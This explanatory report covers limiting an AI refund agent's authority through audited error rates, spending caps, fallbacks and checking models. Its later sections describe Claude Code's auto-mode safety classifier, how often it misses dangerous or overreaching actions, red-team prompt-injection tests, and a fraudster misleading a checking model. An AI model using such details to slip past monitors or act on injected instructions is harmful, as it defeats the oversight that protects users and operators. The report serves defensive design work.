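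Hsu and colleagues expect the agent to recognise when a request is outside its domain and halt, refuse or escalate. Their example is a market research agent that should refuse instructions to act on margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more money. This helps with cases that software can't identify from records. Where software can look up the answer, relying on the agent would again let it judge the limits of its own authority.

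A failed check need not stop all of the work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a hospital robot that may continue when it reaches a poorly lit corridor, but only below a set speed. If a plan falls outside the valid domain, the paper's design cuts it back to the part that is still valid. Likewise, when the refund agent isn't allowed to pay a case, it could still gather the records and draft a reply, and leave the payment to staff. The paper also points to an unsolved problem. If situations gradually drift away from those the domain was certified for, even a definite "inside" result may become unreliable.

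### Falling back without leaving a payment half made

When an automated car leaves its design domain, either a person takes over or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, typically by stopping somewhere safe such as the hard shoulder. ISO calls the second response a minimal risk manoeuvre. At level 3, a driver must be ready to take over when the system issues a request, while a level 4 system must handle the fallback itself.

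Hsu and colleagues adapt this scale to agents. In their tier T3, the agent handles a whole task and asks a person for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. In T4, nobody approves actions as they happen. Software blocks anything outside the limits, the system moves into a tested safe state as far as possible, and a person hears about it afterwards. They say the risk in T3 comes from the handover to a person, because people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and inattentive. A T4 system with a well-tested safe state may therefore be safer than a T3 system with an unreliable human fallback.

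In one respect, falling back is easier in an office. A car can't simply freeze in its lane, but most refunds can wait a day for a member of staff. The difficulty is that a refund involves several systems, and stopping between two of them can leave their records in conflict. Suppose the agent checks the records, marks the camera as refunded, pays and then writes to the customer:

| The agent stops after | What it leaves behind | Suitable fallback |
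|---|---|---|
| Checking the records | No change | Pass the case to staff |
| Marking the camera as refunded | An order that looks refunded and a customer without the money | Remove the mark and pass the case to staff |
| Requesting the payment, with no reply | A payment that may or may not have gone through | Look up the payment before doing anything else |
| Paying | A customer who has the money but no message | Send the message, then tell staff |

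In the last row, the safest response is to finish. Similarly, a car that leaves its design domain on a railway crossing should clear the crossing before it stops. The third row describes the most dangerous case, because an agent that tries again may pay $1,400 twice. Many payment systems let the sender attach a unique reference to each request, so that a retry with the same reference does not trigger a second payment.

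It is also safer for the agent to mark an order as refunded before it pays, because an error caused by an interruption is then easier to notice. The customer is left without a refund and will probably complain. If the agent pays first, an interruption leaves an order that still looks refundable, and the shop may pay again without hearing from anyone.

Hsu and colleagues rank actions by how easily someone can reverse them. A temporary hold on a payment is partly reversible, while releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. For T4, they want evidence that the system can halt dangerous actions, limit the damage, preserve important data and roll back changes. The shop could test this by interrupting trial refunds after every step and checking what each system shows.

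### Two written forms for the whole envelope

The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile, in full the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, is a living document for one agent in one workflow. It has seven sections, and the Forum gives a test for when each is complete. The last column below considers whether a team could complete the section and still leave the limit as "routine refunds":

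| Section | Main requirements for completion | Could "routine refunds" survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Approved mission, limits, escalation triggers and a named owner | Yes |
| B. Operating context | A record of the workflow, systems, types of data and jurisdictions | Yes |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permissions marked as permitted, conditional or prohibited, and an approver for each consequential event | Yes, as a "conditional" permission |
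| D. Controls and enforcement | A technical enforcement point for every limit in section C | Only through a loophole |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | A risk tier, and test results that meet its thresholds | Yes, if the tests use the same word |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Working logs and alerts, and a process for incidents | Yes |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Recorded approvals, review dates and triggers for a new review | Yes |

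Section D matters most because it makes a team name the software that will enforce the limits in section C. A team that has written "routine refunds" there will probably discover that no system has a field to check. The Forum adds that, for any critical limit, safety must not depend solely on oversight by AI. The test for section D has a loophole, because it allows the value being checked to be a label that the agent wrote itself.

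*Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) proposes the second form, a "delegation contract" that is an internal record and not a legal agreement. It covers the purpose of the task, the agent's permissions, the evidence the agent needs before acting, the triggers for escalation, the agent's level of autonomy and the events that require a new approval. At the first of the three levels of autonomy, the agent only advises. At the second, it acts if specified checks succeed. At the third, it completes a defined class of "routine actions" without prior approval. The definition of the third level therefore still uses the vague word "routine", although the contract's other fields are supposed to define the class.

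Holmström fills in a contract for an agent at the second level that answers billing questions. It may send a standard reply about the status of an invoice but may not waive a fee. Its entries vary in how easily software could check them:

| Entry in the billing contract | Can software check it as written? |
|---|---|
| Successful match in the ledger | Yes, if the ledger system reports the match |
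| Repeated complaint | No, it needs a number and a period |
| Hardship language | No, it needs a list of words or a model's judgement |
| Low confidence | No, it needs a threshold and a source other than the agent |
| Maximum harm, by dollar value, type of customer and other categories | No, it names the categories but gives no amounts |

The last entry should include a dollar limit, but even the worked example leaves it out. The blank template has the same weakness. A manager could tick the box giving permission to make financial commitments and leave the amount for a later field that accepts any text.

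Neither form requires checkable values. The Forum's profile comes closer, since a vague limit is likely to cause problems in section D, but it is less helpful for finding a better limit. The delegation contract explicitly prompts the user to state what evidence must exist before the agent acts, which makes it more useful to someone starting from scratch. A shop could use either form if it added columns for each condition's exact value, its source, who writes that source, and what happens if the value is missing.

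The profile Hsu and colleagues use already includes a version of the source column. It labels every important field to show whether someone measured the value, checked it against the running system, took it from a document or simply vouched for it, or whether the value is absent. If a policy gives an agent read-only access but the agent's credential also allows changes, the profile records the conflict.

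The shop's warehouse condition would require the value "received, seal unbroken" for this item and order. That value would come from the warehouse log, which warehouse staff write. If the entry were missing, a person would handle the refund. The shop could not specify a required value for "routine".

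## Setting amounts, frequency limits and tolerated error rates

The refund agent's draft conditions still need numbers. Any figure, such as $100, would make them checkable. But if the limit is too low, reviewing refunds costs the shop more than the reviews save, and if it is too high, the agent's mistakes cost more than the shop saves in staff time. The shop can calculate an amount limit from the cost of a review and the error rates of its reviewers and its agent.

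### When a human review pays for itself

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of amount *L*. If the agent acts alone and gets a share *q* of such refunds wrong, the expected loss is *qL*. If a member of staff reviews the refund at a cost of *c* and still gets a share *r* wrong, the expected cost is *c* + *rL*. The agent should act alone while

(*q* − *r*) × *L* < *c*

In words, the agent's extra error rate times the amount must be below the cost of a review. If the agent errs more often than the reviewer, the two sides are equal at the break-even amount:

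*L*\* = *c* ÷ (*q* − *r*)

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, derives an equivalent rule. Under this rule, some refunds are too small to review. If a review costs $6, a $5 refund isn't worth reviewing even if the agent is always wrong.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) does the same arithmetic in minutes, using an experiment in which management consultants did a task that researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The model saved 11.5 minutes but added 24.5 percentage points of error, so using it saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in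 under 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245). GPT-4 is long out of date, but the calculation can be redone for a newer model with only the time saved and the two error rates.

### Two limits from one audit

Suppose a review costs the shop $6 and its reviewers err in 0.5% of cases. An auditor checks 250 refunds that the agent proposed under the draft conditions and finds 5 wrong, a rate of 2%. The break-even amount is $6 ÷ (0.02 − 0.005), or $400.

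That limit assumes the error rate is exactly 2%, but another 250 refunds might have contained two errors or nine. A one-sided 95% upper confidence bound allows for this. It is the error rate at which an audit of this size would find five errors or fewer only 5% of the time. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method gives a bound of about 4.16%. The break-even amount is then $6 ÷ (0.0416 − 0.005), or about $160.

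The lower limit is safer because the shop loses less if it turns out to be wrong:

- If the shop sets the limit at $400 and the true error rate is 4.16%, each $400 refund that the agent pays alone adds $14.64 in expected losses to save a $6 review. The shop is $8.64 worse off.
- If the shop sets the limit at $160 and the true rate is 2%, staff review refunds just above $160 at a cost of $6 to avoid $2.40 in expected losses. The shop is $3.60 worse off, and the waste shrinks to nothing as the amount approaches $400.

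A shop interested only in its average costs should use its best estimate of the error rate, not a pessimistic one, if the audited refunds resemble future ones. One standard estimate adds an imaginary error and an imaginary correct case to the audit, which gives 6 in 252, or 2.4%, and a limit of about $320. But dishonest customers may change their behaviour once the agent starts paying, and no audit of past refunds can measure that. Starting with a lower limit is safer because the shop can raise it later but may never recover money already paid.

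*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends comparing the upper bound with the tolerated rate. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do the same in *READY or Not*, which presents a method from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent is fit for a job. They also choose the review policy using one set of cases and test it on another. If the policy fails, they do not adjust it to fit the test cases, because those cases would then no longer be an independent check.

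More auditing narrows the gap between the estimate and the bound. If the auditor kept finding errors at a rate of 2%, the limit would rise like this:

| Refunds audited | Errors | Upper bound | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 4.2% | About $160 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% | About $250 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 2.4% | About $315 |

If an audit also costs $6 per refund, auditing 1,000 refunds instead of 250 costs an extra $4,500. The higher limit then saves about $3 on each refund between $160 and $250, so the extra auditing pays for itself after about 1,500 such refunds. Auditing 4,000 instead of 1,000 costs another $18,000, which takes about 10,000 refunds between $250 and $315 to recover. A large retailer might handle that many in a month, but a small shop should probably audit 1,000 or fewer.

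### An audit that finds no errors

An agent with a low but nonzero error rate can easily make no errors in 250 refunds. If the auditor had found none, the estimated error rate would have been 0%, so the agent would have looked more accurate than the reviewers and the formula would have set no limit. With no errors in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n* (the rule of three). For 250 cases, the number that people review first in Utah's programme for AI prescription renewals, the bound is about 1.2%. Using it as the agent's error rate would give a refund limit of about $870.

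The shop can also work backwards from the amount it wants to allow. For the $1,400 camera, the agent's error rate must be below 0.5% + ($6 ÷ $1,400), or about 0.93%. The shop could show this with 95% confidence by auditing 322 refunds and finding no errors. To show that the agent errs no more often than the reviewers, it would need 598 refunds without an error. The audited refunds would have to be for expensive goods with complete warehouse records, because accurate refunds on kettles are poor evidence that the agent will handle cameras accurately.

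Dividing the audit into categories leaves less evidence for each one. If the 250 refunds are split equally among ten product categories, a category with no errors in its 25 refunds could still have an error rate of 11%, which supports a limit of only about $55. The shop would also rely on ten separate bounds. If they are independent and each has a 5% chance of being too low, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is too low. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* suggests dividing the 5% chance of error among the bounds, which makes each one stricter.

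Related cases also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If 40 of the audited refunds went to one customer, they may all be right or wrong for the same reason. The auditor could count them as a single case, or sample customers instead of refunds.

### Costs and errors that the rule misses

The formula assumes that the agent errs equally often on small and large refunds. Fraudsters have more reason to attempt large ones, so the shop should check the error rate by amount. Suppose 200 of the audited refunds were for less than $100 and included two errors, while the other 50 were larger and included three. The overall error rate is still 2%, but the upper bound is 3.1% for the small refunds and about 15% for the large ones. The break-even amount is then about $230 for the small refunds, which are all below it, and only about $42 for the large ones, which are all above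 it. The shop should therefore set the agent's limit at $100 instead of $160.

The formula also assumes that a wrong refund costs the shop exactly the amount refunded. If the shop usually recovers half the money, the break-even amount doubles. If it recovers nothing and each mistake takes $20 of staff time to investigate, the break-even amount falls by $20.

A reviewer's error rate can change when the agent improves. In a test described in *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers checked drafts with a true error rate of 30%. Those told the rate was 3% looked fewer things up and let more errors through. Human reviewers may have a similar problem, because people tend to over-trust reliable systems. The shop can measure its reviewers' error rate by adding known incorrect refunds to their queue. A rough estimate is enough here, because even perfect reviewers would lower the $160 limit only to about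 $144.

Staff may lack the time to review every refund above the limit. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when the number of reviews is fixed, costs are lowest if staff review the cases with the largest expected saving. If the error rate is the same for refunds of all sizes, staff would start with the largest. The rest should wait for review, because letting the agent pay them when the queue is full would effectively raise its limit in busy weeks.

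Some errors cause harm that is hard to price. For example, a message sent to the wrong customer can reveal someone's address to a violent former partner. An error rate that combined these errors with small refund overpayments would hide them, so the shop should set a separate maximum rate for them or not let the agent take the action alone.

To limit rare large losses, the shop should decide the largest single loss it will risk without a person's approval, and apply that ceiling even if the formula permits more. An audit of 250 or even 4,000 refunds will probably miss an error that occurs once in 10,000, and the break-even amount grows without limit as the agent's measured error rate approaches the reviewers'. The shop's existing sign-off limit for a junior employee is a reasonable starting point for the ceiling.

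### Limits on totals

The break-even rule applies to one refund at a time. If the agent's errors were independent and its error rate were 4.2%, 2,000 refunds of $160 would include about 84 wrong ones, costing about $13,400. But if a software update made the warehouse log record every expected parcel as received with its seal unbroken, all copies of the agent would rely on that faulty log. In that case, 2,000 wrong refunds of $160 would cost $320,000, even though none exceeded the limit.

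The shop therefore needs limits on how much the agent pays to one customer and on how much all its copies pay in a day. A customer limit also reduces what people can gain by splitting a large claim into smaller ones. The shop can set this limit from past accounts. If 98% of customers with a refund had no more than two in any 30 days, a limit of two refunds in 30 days would send few honest customers to staff. The customer who returned boxes of bricks would have received $180 before a person looked at the account, instead of $3,600.

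The daily limit depends on how much the shop could afford to lose and how quickly it would notice a fault. Suppose staff compare refunds with the goods on the shelves every weekday morning, so the longest gap between checks is the three days from Friday to Monday. The agent holds each refund for one day, during which staff can cancel it. A fault that begins just after Friday's check could therefore send out two days' refunds before Monday's. If the shop can bear a loss of $20,000, the calculation is:

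daily limit = $20,000 ÷ (3 days − 1 day) = $10,000

The limit also has to leave room for ordinary work. A limit of $10,000 is high enough if the agent's refunds reach $8,000 on a normal busy day. If they reach $15,000, the shop would need a higher limit, and would have to check at weekends, hold refunds for longer or accept a larger possible loss. When the agent reaches the limit, staff handle the remaining refunds, and someone should find out why the total was so high.

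These calculations fill in most of the blanks in the refund agent's conditions, though some numbers depend on the shop's policy or its appetite for loss:

| Limit | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Single refund | $160 | Cost of review and upper bound on the agent's error rate |
| Time to return goods | 30 days | The shop's published returns policy |
| Refunds to one account in 30 days | 2, totalling at most $250 | Past accounts, and the loss the shop accepts from one customer |
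| Hold before payment | 24 hours | Time for staff to cancel, weighed against customers' wait |
| Refunds by all copies in any 24 hours | $10,000 | Affordable loss and time to notice a fault |

### One total for every copy of the agent

A separate limit for each copy of an agent does not limit the total. Twenty copies with a daily limit of $10,000 each could pay $200,000 a day. Even a shared limit can fail if two copies check it at the same moment. If $200 remains, each may pay $160, and together they would exceed the limit by $120.

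The software can prevent this by reserving the money before the agent pays. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes the same problem when one agent hands work to several others, each of which could receive the same remaining budget. It proposes setting aside a separate part of the budget for each agent, so that agents running in parallel cannot together spend more than the total.

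If a payment request gets no reply, the reservation should also stay in place until somebody knows the outcome. Releasing it before then could let the agent spend the same money twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes tying each reservation to one action, a maximum charge and a unique key. The total stayed within its budget in the crashes, retries, duplicate messages and late payments the paper evaluated.

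Other proposals differ on whether they keep a running total. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, puts a spending ceiling in each token that an agent presents. The token check does not track cumulative spending, so the software running the agents must. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget for a whole session, with ceilings on six things, including cumulative potential damage and irreversible effects. Such ceilings help limit actions that have no price. For example, a shop could let its agents change at most 50 delivery addresses a day.

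In their 2026 review of 89 sources on agent authorisation, Surapani and colleagues name runtime enforcement and "aggregation bounds" as the main unresolved gaps. They use "aggregation bounds" to mean limits on the information an agent can combine, rather than on total amounts of money. An assistant allowed to read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts might infer a relationship that no single source reveals. Of the ten families of security mechanism they assess, two partly address this problem and eight do not address it.

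Money is easier to limit than information because software can add up refunds. It has no comparable way to add up what an agent has learned from a customer's orders, messages and address. A shop could have a sound daily limit on refunds and still not know whether its agent has inferred that a customer is ill or away from home.

### Spending caps in agent payment systems

Commercial systems already cap what agents spend. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes an Amazon cloud service that lets agents pay for data, software services and web content. Each payment belongs to a session with a maximum total and an expiry time. Software outside the model checks every payment against the session's budget before signing it. Amazon caps spending partly because an agent might pay again after an unexpected retry or misread a response as permission to spend.

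The example in AWS's *Create a payment session* lets an agent spend up to $100 over 60 minutes. AWS's *create_payment_session* allows developers to set the expiry time between 15 minutes and eight hours. But each session covers a single interaction with an agent, so a faulty program that opened 2,000 sessions capped at $160 each could spend $320,000. The organisation therefore also needs a limit that applies across sessions.

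AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an open protocol for agents that shop on a person's behalf. Before leaving the agent to work alone, the user signs a conditional mandate, such as one to buy a pair of shoes if the price falls below $100. According to an explainer by Eco, the payment part can include a budget, permitted payees and a maximum number of purchases. The protocol recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task.

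To prevent double spending, the protocol forbids the shopping agent from presenting another such mandate unless the previous one was rejected. This makes the agent's side responsible for compliance, although the protocol treats agents as potential attackers. A bank or shop that wants a firm limit on total spending should therefore keep its own count. The current version also does not cover delegation between shopping agents, so it has no rule for dividing a budget between them.

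A cap limits how much an agent can waste, but an agent can stay within it and still buy useless things. *The agent-autonomy question is really an authority question*, an article from the consultancy Okoone, makes this point about an agent with $10 for a research task and at most $2 per supplier. The refund agent could likewise stay below $10,000 a day and still pay the wrong customers, so the shop has to keep auditing a sample of its refunds.

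### Who chooses the tolerated error rate

An organisation can also start with an error rate it will tolerate and look for the cheapest way to meet it. Chatrath and colleagues do this by combining work an agent does alone with work that people review. If the refund agent handles a share *a* of cases alone with error rate *q*, and people review the rest with error rate *r*, the overall error rate is *aq* + (1 − *a*)*r*. With an upper bound of 4.16% for *q* and a rate of 0.5% for *r*, a shop that tolerates 2% overall could let the agent handle about 41% of refunds alone.

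A test of the method on 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patients' records used each agent's stated confidence to decide which answers a person should review. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach the target of 76% correct, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Agents with similar error rates can therefore need different amounts of review, depending on how well the organisation can pick out their mistakes.

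The method does not set the 76% target, so somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable for nearly a quarter of the answers to be wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* leaves the maximum error rate to the "workflow owner", the person responsible for the work, and recommends that business, control and risk staff help define the losses. The team that built the agent is a poor choice to set the rate, because a higher limit makes its product look more successful. The owner should also write the limit down before the audit, since a disappointing result would make it tempting to loosen it.

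In the refund example, the shop pays for both the reviews and most of the mistakes, so it has good reason to balance the two. But the $6 cost of a review doesn't include the customer's wait. If the shop values that wait at $4, the cost of a review becomes $10 and the agent's limit rises from about $160 to about $270.

Counting only the shop's money can also make a customer's loss look like a gain. If the agent pays a customer $35 instead of $350, the customer loses $315 and the shop keeps it. The auditor should count this as a $315 error, just as if the agent had overpaid by that amount.

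When other people bear most of the losses, the organisation should not choose the tolerated rate alone. If an agent wrongly changes the email address on an account, a thief may take over the account while the shop loses almost nothing, so a break-even calculation based on the shop's costs would permit far too many such errors. EU lawmakers set the maximum fraud rates at which payment providers may skip authentication, so a provider cannot choose a higher rate to make payments faster. A shop without such a rule could ask what error rate its customers would accept if they knew about it, and publish the rate it chooses.

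## Deciding what a fixed rule, a model or a person should judge

The refund agent's conditions now have numbers, but some of what the shop meant by "routine" isn't recorded in any database. For example, a customer can meet every condition while returning an unopened heater and mentioning that another one caught fire. The shop can write another rule for such cases, have a second model check the agent's actions, or send the cases to staff.

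### The case against writing everything down

In 1958 the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car falls within the rule's "core", where the wording settles the matter, while roller skates fall within its "penumbra", where a judge has to decide. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts the reply by Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, who asked about a group that wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is ordinarily called a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose.

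The shop has the same problem with the heater. The eight conditions are already exact, but none of them is about fires, so more exact wording would not help.

In *The Concept of Law*, as quoted by the legal philosopher Roger Shiner, Hart says that rule-makers suffer from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in those they did not foresee. The second problem is harder for the shop to solve. It might have learned from better records that customers sometimes report fires, but it would still have to decide whether such a report should delay the customer's money.

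Hart called this unsettled quality of rules "open texture". *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991) argues that Hart was mainly arguing, as a matter of policy, that officials should have room for discretion when they apply rules, and was not claiming that language forces them to use it. An organisation could adopt a different policy. *On the Open Texture of Law* (Schauer, 2011) argues that Hart was wrong to treat open texture as a necessary feature of law. A legal system can choose to follow a rule's wording even when the result is silly, because people then know what to expect, and software that enforces fixed conditions always follows the wording in this way.

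Schauer's earlier book *Playing by the Rules* explains that a rule relies on a generalisation that serves its purpose in most cases, so it covers some cases it should leave out and misses others it should cover. When a rule gives an agent permission to act, the agent handles the cases wrongly covered and needlessly escalates those wrongly left out. A park keeper who follows the wording turns the memorial away, and that decision might never be reconsidered. But a refund outside the agent's permission goes to an employee who can consider the purpose of the policy. Fuller's objection is therefore weak against a narrow permission, which makes some customers wait, but much stronger against the assumption that every refund inside the permission is safe.

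### When a rule is worth writing

The economic case for rules depends largely on how often a question comes up. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers fix before people act, from standards, whose content a judge supplies afterwards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply. If a rule costs *F* to write and *a* to apply, and a standard costs *s* to apply, the rule is cheaper over *n* cases when

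*n* × (*s* − *a*) > *F*

Suppose the shop spends $600 of staff time deciding on a rule for returns with a missing manual. Software can apply the rule at almost no cost, while a person's judgment costs $6 per case, so the rule pays for itself after 100 cases. If the rule's bluntness leads to mistakes that cost $2 more per case than a reviewer's, it pays for itself after 150. An agent that handles 3,000 of these returns a year reaches 150 in under three weeks. If relatives ask for a dead customer's refund twice a year, a $600 rule for those requests would take at least 50 years to pay for itself, so a person should decide them.

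Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its complexity. A rule fixed in advance can be detailed, so the shop could list a different deduction for each missing part. Another advantage of rules is that people are more likely to follow them if they can easily look them up. A customer who knows that the agent requires an unbroken seal may leave the seal intact.

Language models change this calculation because they make standards cheap to apply. If a model can judge a return for two cents, a rule saves only two cents a case and takes 30,000 cases to recover its $600 cost. Whether the rule is worth writing then depends mostly on how well and how consistently the model judges.

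Before choosing, the shop can measure how much its wording leaves open. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* by asking raters whether a policy permits each of a set of cases. If a share *x* says yes, the disagreement score for that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), and the policy's score is the average over all cases. If five out of ten employees would accept a worn jacket, that case scores 1, the maximum; if nine would, it scores 0.36. The score is useful only for comparing policies on the same cases with the same raters. Asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity directly worked badly in a test that included policies that sounded decisive but divided the raters.

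Dong and colleagues also found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support in two large public discussions, contrary to the common belief that vague wording helps people agree. They cite Hall and Paschal's finding that in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, a contract's clarity score helped predict whether traders would later dispute it.

### How consistently models apply a standard

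A model can consider facts that no database holds, and there is evidence that it can do so sensibly. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that models, like people, consider both a rule's wording and its purpose when judging whether someone broke it. Changing the instructions and the answer scale affected the judgements but did not remove this pattern.

The law professor Eric Posner found that AI models followed legal rules more strictly than human judges did. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the experiments, which Posner presented in an April 2026 lecture. Sympathy for a defendant in a war crimes case influenced the judges slightly but had no effect on the models. In a dispute about which jurisdiction's law applied, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, while the models applied the governing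 rules correctly every time. Posner suspects that this strictness is also a weakness, since law students are similarly rigid and few people would want them as judges.

Models are less consistent when the text leaves more to judgment. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 difficult questions to then-leading models. The models sometimes changed their answer about which side should win, even when the text was identical and the randomness setting was zero. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models could judge the ordinary meaning of legal language. Their answers varied with the form of the question and matched people's answers only moderately at best. Most of the models it tested had little further training after learning from raw text, so current models may do better.

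Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had models decide which of two chatbot answers better fitted a written principle. Two different models agreed 73% of the time when both thought the principle applied, and a model agreed with itself 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Clifford and colleagues conclude that written principles have to be tested together with whatever applies them. The shop would therefore need to repeat its tests whenever it replaced the model.

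Better wording helps, but it can change what a rule demands. In a study by He and colleagues, a model reworded five rules that gave different answers depending on how they were read, and the disagreement fell almost to zero on new conversations. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, while the new version only forbade promoting or condoning it. Most people who checked the revision saw no substantial change in meaning, yet a response that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the new rule and arguably fails the old one.

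The models that He and colleagues tested also tended to read rules broadly. A broad reading makes a prohibition block more actions and a permission allow more. Giving a checking model reasons to stop an action is therefore probably safer than giving it reasons to approve one.

### A model that checks another model's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a separate model to make permission decisions. It originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative that divides the decisions like this:

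1. Fixed rules allow tools that cannot change anything, such as searching files, as well as narrow permissions that the user has set.
2. Another fixed rule allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later.
3. A separate model, called a classifier, judges everything else, including most commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

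The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reconsiders with written reasoning. The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through:

| Test | Error measured | Quick stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
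| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

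The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. This prevents the agent from influencing the classifier's decision with its explanations, and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier. However, the classifier also cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

A refund classifier could not ignore outside text so completely, because the only evidence of the heater fire is in the customer's message. That message is also where a fraudster would try to mislead the classifier. The shop can still withhold the agent's reasoning from the classifier.

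The check should also use a separate model. Otherwise the agent would be setting its own limit, and models seem to be poor judges of their own work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A refund agent might likewise favour its own decision over a colleague's objection.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two outside tests of how well the system resists attempts to mislead it. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that the agents read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

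The second result is weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times. If each scenario counts as one case, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 4%. Even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded on average, so the agents resisted nearly all of them without the classifier.

### How well people review an agent's actions

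Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. To test how well people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

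The testers became less careful as they handled more requests. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. Requiring approval from both would have added little, because the testers caught only six commands that the classifier had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or just under 90%.

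People protecting their own systems may be more careful than these testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product works. It reports a difference in real use too. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not assigned to a mode at random, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

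Frequent requests for approval also lead people to weaken the fixed rules. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules so that the classifier still checks the commands they would have allowed.

People seem to think harder about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some of those plans as unsuitable rather than dangerous, so the two rates do not measure the same thing. Still, a shop is likely to get more careful decisions by asking an employee about one unusual refund than by asking about every tool call the agent makes to process it. Anthropic recommends that users personally review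 high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Dividing the refund decisions

The shop can combine the three so that a mistake by the model never gives the agent more authority:

1. Staff list the questions that the existing conditions leave open, using disputed and unusual past cases.
2. They estimate how often each question arises and what a rule would cost, and write rules for the frequent ones.
3. Software enforces all the fixed limits, which neither the agent nor the checking model can change or waive.
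4. A separate model looks at each refund that meets the limits and checks it against a list of reasons to stop, such as a mention of fire, injury or a threat. It can send the refund to staff or raise no objection.
5. The shop names the kinds of case that always go to a person, including claims supported only by a photograph and requests from a dead customer's relatives.

The agent pays a refund alone only if the refund meets every fixed condition and the model raises no objection. The model can therefore reduce the set of refunds the agent pays alone, but can't add to it. A customer who completely fools the model still can't get more than two refunds totalling $250 in 30 days on one account. If the model could approve exceptions, a persuasive message might get a customer $1,400, and the same message might work on every copy of the model.

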